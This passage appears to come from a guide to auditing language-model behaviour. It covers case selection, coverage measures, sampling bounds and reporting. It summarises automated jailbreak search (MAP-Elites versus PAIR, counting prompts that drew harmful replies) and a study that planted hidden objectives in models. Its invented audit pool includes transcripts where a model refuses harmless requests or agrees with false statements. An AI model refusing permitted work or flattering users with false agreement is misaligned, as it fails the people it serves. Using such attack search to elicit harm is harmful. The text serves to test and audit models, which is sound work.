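Quality-diversity search goes further and generates nearly all of its cases. It looks for the worst prompt of each kind rather than the single worst prompt overall. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) applied MAP-Elites, a standard version of this search, to three fairly small language models. They scored each prompt on how indirectly it makes its request and on how much authority the user claims. They divided each score into 25 steps, which gives a grid of 625 cells.

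The search started from 100 prompts and ran 15,000 cycles. Each cycle took a prompt from a random filled cell, changed it, and sent the new version to the model under test. Two judge models scored the reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the result. The new prompt went into the cell for its two scores if that cell was empty or held a prompt with a lower result.

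Munshi and colleagues compared this with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make the attack work. They gave both methods the same number of queries.

| Model tested | Cells filled, MAP-Elites | Cells filled, PAIR | Cells above 0.5, MAP-Elites | Cells above 0.5, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0% | 61.4% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.3% | 63.2% | 146 | 73 |
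| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 58.6% | 0 | 0 |

MAP-Elites found more kinds of harmful reply on two of the models, but its coverage was barely ahead of PAIR's on Llama-3-8B and far behind on GPT-OSS-20B. Both methods did much better than random prompts, which filled 5.3% of the cells on Llama-3-8B. Results can also vary a lot between runs. In three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3, coverage averaged 27.9%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points.

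No method scored above 0.50 against GPT-5-Mini, which Munshi and colleagues take as a sign of strong safety training, but the exact figure may come partly from the scoring. Half of each score appears to depend on whether the judges voted safe or unsafe, so a reply that both judged safe couldn't score above 0.50, however confident they were. If so, the model's average of 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean that its replies were moderately harmful.

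Unlike selecting cases from logs, a grid search can find failures that no user has triggered yet. But it doesn't show how often those failures occur in use. Keeping the highest score in each cell also keeps the judges' worst mistakes, so the auditor has to rerun the highest-scoring prompts and read the replies, as with extreme cases from the logs.

The number of axes limits grids more than archetypoids. Twelve axes with only five steps each would give about 244 million cells, but an auditor can ask for twelve archetypoids with any number of axes. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that using two axes loses information. They also tested only single messages, so their maps can't show failures that build up over a conversation.

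An auditor could combine the two approaches by starting the search from the prompts of selected real cases, so that it explores around behaviour that has already occurred. The search on Llama-3-8B left 370 harmful replies, too many to read in an afternoon. After a search like that, the auditor can score the replies on the original axes and select archetypoids from them.

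## Measuring coverage and stating what the audit can claim

The auditor now has a set of labelled cases and tests built from them, and has to report how much of the pool the cases cover. Coverage has several definitions, and the same selection can score 100% under one definition and 1% under another.

### Five measures and their blind spots

Three selections from the invented pool show how far the measures disagree. The empty circle in the table is the largest circle centred inside the pool's hull that contains no selected case.

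| Selected transcripts | Share of the hull's area | Cases within 1.5 of a selected one | Radius of largest empty circle | Mean distance between selected cases | Cases outside the selected hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 3 of 323 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 0 |
| One each at (2, 2), (6, 2) and (2, 6) | 16% | 320 of 323 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| One at (2, 2), with B and C | 60% | 122 of 323 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 1 |

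Hull volume, or area on two axes, measures how far the selection extends. It doesn't measure coverage between the corners, so A, B and C get the maximum score although they are far from nearly all the other transcripts. It also becomes hard to interpret as axes are added. If a selection's hull has the same shape as the pool's but is 90% as wide in every direction, it has 81% of the pool's area on two axes and 28% of its volume on twelve. Twelve cases on twelve axes have zero volume, because a solid in twelve dimensions needs at least 13 corners.

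The share of cases within a set distance $r$ of a selected one is

$$\text{share}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{\, i : \min_k \lVert x_i - a_k \rVert \le r \,\Big\}$$

where # means "the number of". This is a measure of density coverage, since a group of 100 similar transcripts counts 100 times. The three medoids miss only A, B and C, which costs them less than 1%. The result also depends on $r$. At a distance of 3, A, B and C cover 103 transcripts, and at 4.5 both they and the medoids cover all 323. An auditor who reports this share without the distance has reported very little.

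Coverage measures support if it counts space instead of cases, but the medoids still score higher. About 42% of the hull's area lies within 1.5 of a medoid, compared with 7% for A, B and C. Most of the circle around a corner falls outside the hull, so a corner covers less of the hull than a case in the middle.

The largest empty region shows where the selection has its biggest hole. For A, B and C, the hole is centred on (5, 5), 7.1 from each of them. The score depends only on this hole, however well the selection covers the rest. The pool may also have no cases in the hole, and then no selection can fill it. The pool here has its own gap around (5, 5), so reading every case in it would still leave a hole there.

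The mean distance between selected cases is easy to compute, but it can be higher for a set with duplicates than for a more varied one. B, C and an exact copy of each have a mean distance of 9.4. A, B, C and a transcript at (2, 2) have a mean of 8.9, although they include four kinds of behaviour instead of two. The smallest distance between any two selected cases detects exact copies, but a single pair of near-copies brings it close to zero even if the other cases are well spread.

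The last measure is the residual, what remains outside the selected hull. It is the mixture error that archetypoid analysis minimises, so the auditor already has it. For the medoids it is 48, or 2% of the pool's total squared distance from its mean. An auditor who reported that the medoids explain 98% of the variance would be correct, but would have missed both serious failures. The largest single residual, 4.5 for both B and C, is much more informative than the total. However, even an isolated transcript can have a residual of zero if it lies in the interior, so this measure can miss it.

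Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a residual similarly, but on a model's internal activity. They trained a shared library of features on four language models and used it to describe a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. The library left 73% of the variation in Qwen's activity unexplained, compared with 31% to 41% for the four models it was trained on. Wu and Che then trained a second set of features only on the unexplained part. When they planted hidden objectives in two models, the top-ranked feature from the unexplained part matched the planted objective in all six runs. An auditor of transcripts can do the equivalent by reading the unselected cases furthest from their mixtures.

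No single measure is enough, but hull share and the share of cases within a set distance make a good pair because each detects gaps in coverage that the other misses. A, B, C and the three medoids together span the whole hull, and all 323 transcripts are within 1.5 of one of them, but this requires reading six transcripts instead of three. Neither the five measures nor the selection methods can detect the transcript that leaks a home address.

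### Spreading simulated people across a range

Work on simulated users makes the most explicit case for measuring support. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, argues that a stress test should not aim to match the average user, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the critical failures. A simulated population can match real statistics closely and still leave those users out.

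They wrote programs that take a short description of a setting and produce 25 personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary people. A language model then answered a questionnaire as each persona, and its average answers on each of the questionnaire's two or three axes gave the persona's position in space. The 50 questionnaires covered subjects from old age in rural Japan to mass job losses from AI in 2035. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits code and keeps the versions that score best, improved the programs over 500 rounds.

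The score combined six measures: hull volume, the share of the space near a persona, the size of the largest empty region, the mean and smallest distances between personas, and the difference from an ideally even spread. Paglieri and colleagues used several because each is easy to game. For example, a few outliers can produce a large hull with an empty middle, and personas can be far apart on average but still leave large gaps.

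Paglieri and colleagues set the distance for the second measure by generating ideally even sets of 25 points and using the distance at which such a set covers 99% of the space. This is a sensible method that an auditor can also use, but the distance shrinks as the number of points grows, so scores are comparable only between selections of the same size. When they went from 25 personas to 100, the share covered fell from 0.82 to 0.59, although the hull nearly doubled.

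On ten questionnaires that played no part in the search, the best program compared with four alternatives as follows.

| Source of the personas | Hull volume | Share of space covered | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 0.36 | 0.82 | 2.72 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US population statistics | 0.24 | 0.73 | 2.56 |
| A program that Claude Opus 4.6 improved for diversity | 0.18 | 0.65 | 2.41 |
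| Concordia's standard program | 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
| A name and nothing else | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The paper's claim that the evolved program has a large lead on every measure is slightly too strong. The Claude program came closer to an even spread than the evolved program on the questionnaires used for the search, and again in the test with 100 personas. In that larger test, the hull for Nemotron Personas shrank from 0.24 to 0.08 as the number of personas rose, though more random draws from the same collection should normally give a larger hull. The evolved program was also given the axes the questionnaire would measure, while Nemotron's personas came from a fixed collection.

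A program designed to maximise diversity might produce unrealistic personas. Three language models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 personas as realistic, but they may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote them. A comparison with 1,000 real people's answers to a personality test is better evidence. Of 100 personas from the evolved program, 98% fell within the range of the real answers. Together they covered 62.9% of that range, compared with 54.1% for the Claude program and 51.5% for Nemotron, so even the best program missed more than a third of it.

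All of these cases are synthetic, so a failure with an invented user doesn't show that anyone like that has used the system. The same limit applies to failures on prompts from a grid search.

### High coverage from a thin line

A selection can also score well on coverage yet vary in too few ways. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight language models the same 1,144 detailed personas and a 44-question personality test, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people. They drew a sphere around each real person's answers that reached to a nearby person's answers. Their coverage measure is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated persona.

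A drawing illustrates the weakness of coverage as a measure. In it, a single thin line of points winds through most of the spheres and gets a coverage of 0.89. The line is hypothetical, but Qwen3-4B came close to the same problem. It had the highest coverage of the eight models, 0.80, but its answers varied in only about half as many independent ways as people's did (7.3 against 14.4).

Those figures come from a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality. If $r_\ell$ is the distance from a case $x$ to its $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

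$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}_k(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The estimate measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance roughly doubles the number on a line, quadruples it on a flat surface and multiplies it by eight in a solid, so the estimate is close to 1, 2 or 3 respectively.

The invented pool can show the same failure. Suppose it also had transcripts at (7, 3) and (3, 7), and the auditor selected those two with B and C. Then 204 of the 325 transcripts (63%) would be within 1.5 of a selected case. But all four cases lie on a line, so their hull has no area, and the auditor would see only a trade-off between refusing and agreeing. A dozen cases are too few to estimate dimensionality from neighbours. A simpler check is whether the selected cases all lie on or near a line or flat surface.

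A model can also have high dimensionality but low coverage. MiniMax-M2-Her varied in more ways than people do, with a dimensionality score of 22.3, but its coverage was 0.06 because its answers mostly lay outside the human range. Results also changed with the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the second-lowest coverage on the personality test, 0.16, but the highest dimensionality of any model on moral questions. An audit should therefore report coverage for a specific set of axes, not for the model's behaviour in general. Xiao and colleagues think their estimate of the gap is conservative because the human comparison group was entirely American.

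### A benchmark of diversity measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on data whose diversity they controlled. They built series of five datasets in which only one thing increased: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another. They scored each measure on how well it ranked the five datasets from least to most diverse, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

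Most measures did well on artificial points and worse on sentences from Wikipedia. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each item's distances to the others are spread, did best on the sentences, with an average of 0.88. The mean distance between items did only about half as well on sentences as on artificial points, and Su and colleagues advise against using this popular measure. Hull volume did worst, but they computed it on a two-dimensional version of the data because 384 dimensions were too many, so the result is weak evidence about hull volume on a few named axes.

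Their ranking may not carry over to audits. Each dataset had 10,000 items, and an audit selection may have twelve. Graph Entropy also divides every distance by a total, so scaling all the distances up or down doesn't change the score. For example, the three medoids form a triangle of the same shape as A, B and C, so with ordinary distances both sets score about 2.05, even though one triangle has six times the area of the other. The benchmark also rewards evenness, which an auditor looking for rare failures may not want. Its measures use only the items in the set, but an auditor has the whole pool and should compare the selection with it.

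The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of measure. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models. With an embedding that captured meaning, the mean distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With an embedding that captured style, the figures were 0.348 and 0.089. The models' essays varied about as much as the human essays in meaning, but far less in style.

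### Why extreme cases can't give a rate

In the invented pool, 2 of the 323 transcripts (0.6%) score 9 or more. Among A, B and C, 2 of the 3 (67%) do, only because the selection favoured extreme scores. Reading additional extreme cases doesn't correct this bias, because they come from the same search.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a population covering the full range can always be resampled to match any target distribution, but this requires knowing the target. The judge's scores provide it for measured behaviour, but the distribution is unknown for anything that only a reader can recognise, such as an invented quotation.

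Random draws supply it. Suppose the auditor reads 30 transcripts at random and finds no invented quotations. If a share $p$ of a very large pool had one, the chance of 30 clean readings would be $(1-p)^{30}$. The largest $p$ that leaves this chance at 5% is the upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

So the auditor can claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 9.5% of transcripts have an invented quotation. Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives a quick approximation, here 10%. In a pool of 323, the bound is slightly tighter, at 29 transcripts or 9.0%, because no transcript is drawn twice. If one of the 30 had an invented quotation, the bound for a large pool would rise to about 15%.

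The claim has to be this modest because thirty random draws from the invented pool would miss both B and C 82% of the time. To bring the bound below 1% in a large pool, the auditor would need 299 clean readings.

The bound also covers only failures that the readers would notice. If they catch 80% of invented quotations, the real bound is 9.5% divided by 0.8, or about 12%. Financial auditors treat the risk of missing errors in the items they check as separate from sampling risk. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, says that an auditor can check every transaction and still miss an error by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise what a document shows. It adds that checking recorded debts doesn't reliably reveal unrecorded ones. Similarly, a sample of logs can't reveal what the logging system failed to save.

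### Weighting by the chance of selection

An auditor can combine extreme cases with random ones in a single estimate if each case's chance of selection is known. Each case that has the failure counts as one divided by that chance:

$$\widehat{T} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if case $i$ has the failure and 0 if it doesn't, $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection, and $\widehat{T}$ is the estimated number of failures in the pool. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It works because a failure with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten when it is selected, so on average it counts as one.

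Suppose the auditor always reads A, B and C and draws 30 of the other 320 transcripts at random. The three corners count once each, and each random case counts 320/30, or about 10.7, times. If B, C and three of the random cases contain an invented quotation, the estimate is 2 + 3 × (320/30) = 34 transcripts, or 10.5% of the pool. Dividing the five failures by the 33 transcripts read would give 15%.

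The method fails if some cases had no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for them. A purely extreme selection has this problem, since it was certain to choose A, B and C and leave out the other 320. Fitting from different random starting points doesn't solve this, because most of the pool would still never be selected. The selection chances also have to be fixed before anyone reads the cases. An auditor who adds a case because its neighbour looked suspicious should report it, but leave it out of the estimate.

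Large weights make estimates unstable. If the auditor draws 30 cases from 4,970, a single failure among them adds about 166 to the estimated total of failures. The range of uncertainty therefore belongs next to the estimate, even when it is very wide.

### An illustrative plan for 60 cases

Suppose the pool has 5,000 conversations scored on twelve axes, and the auditor can read 60. At forty minutes each, that takes 40 hours. One way to divide them is this:

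| Part of the selection | Cases | What the auditor can report from it |
|---|---|---|
| Archetypoids | 12 | Which extremes occur on the measured axes |
| Unselected cases furthest from their mixtures | 6 | What the twelve extremes fail to describe |
| Medoids | 12 | What the main groups look like, with their sizes |
| Random draws from the whole pool | 30 | Rates, errors by the judge, and behaviour nobody measured |

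Half the budget goes to random draws because only they support an estimate of a rate or give unmeasured behaviour anywhere in the pool a fair chance of turning up. If every random draw reads clean, the upper bound on the rate falls slowly as draws are added, from 13.9% with 20 draws to 9.5% with 30 and 7.2% with 40. Using all 60 readings for random draws would lower it to 4.9%, but would find a one-off failure only 1.2% of the time.

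The medoids cover groups that are too small for the random sample to catch reliably and too ordinary to be extreme. A group that makes up 2% of the pool has a 45% chance of appearing among 30 random draws, but if it has its own cluster, the medoid guarantees that the auditor reads one example. The six cases with the largest residuals guard against a K that is too small. If the mixtures leave almost no residual, the auditor can replace those six cases with ones chosen by furthest-first selection.

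No experiment supports these exact numbers, and the split should depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. If one serious failure would be enough to stop a release, it seems reasonable to move six readings from the medoids to the extremes before that release. If a regulator has asked only for a rate, nearly all 60 readings should be chosen at random.

The order of work matters more than the exact split. The auditor should make the random draws first and from the whole pool, so that extreme cases have the same chance of being drawn as any others. If a random draw also turns out to be an archetypoid, it counts in both parts and leaves one spare reading. Someone should then shuffle the 60 transcripts and hide which part each came from, because a reader who knows that a transcript is "extreme" may look harder for problems. The auditor should report the results of each part in separate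 tables.

### A model statement of findings

The final report has to tie each claim to the evidence that produced it. Wu and Che, for example, found a cluster of features about public order and emergency powers in Qwen. They describe it as evidence relative to the four reference models and the prompts they used, and say explicitly that it isn't a claim about the model in itself.

For the invented pool, a statement could read as follows:

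> The auditors examined 323 recorded transcripts of [model and version], collected from [source] between [dates]. A judge model scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for refusing harmless requests and for agreeing with false statements. The auditors selected extreme cases using only these two scores. Archetypoid analysis with K = 3, on unscaled scores, selected transcripts A, B and C. Mixtures of their scores reproduce the scores of every other transcript in the pool. The model refused every harmless request in B and agreed with every false statement in C. These cases show that both behaviours occurred, but not how often. By the judge's scores, 2 of the 323 transcripts (0.6%) reached 9 or more on either measure. The auditors also read 30 transcripts drawn at random from the whole pool and found no disclosure of personal data. With 95% confidence, at most 29 of the 323 transcripts (9%) contain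 a disclosure that these readers would have recognised. The auditors did not search the rest of the pool for behaviour that the two scores leave out. The findings do not extend to requests that no user made, to other versions of the model, or to use outside the recorded period.

The invented pool contains a disclosure, the transcript with the home address, and 30 random draws would miss it 91% of the time. If they did, the statement would still be true, but "The model does not disclose personal data" would be false. "The selected cases cover all of the model's behaviour" would also be false, even though A, B and C span 100% of the hull.
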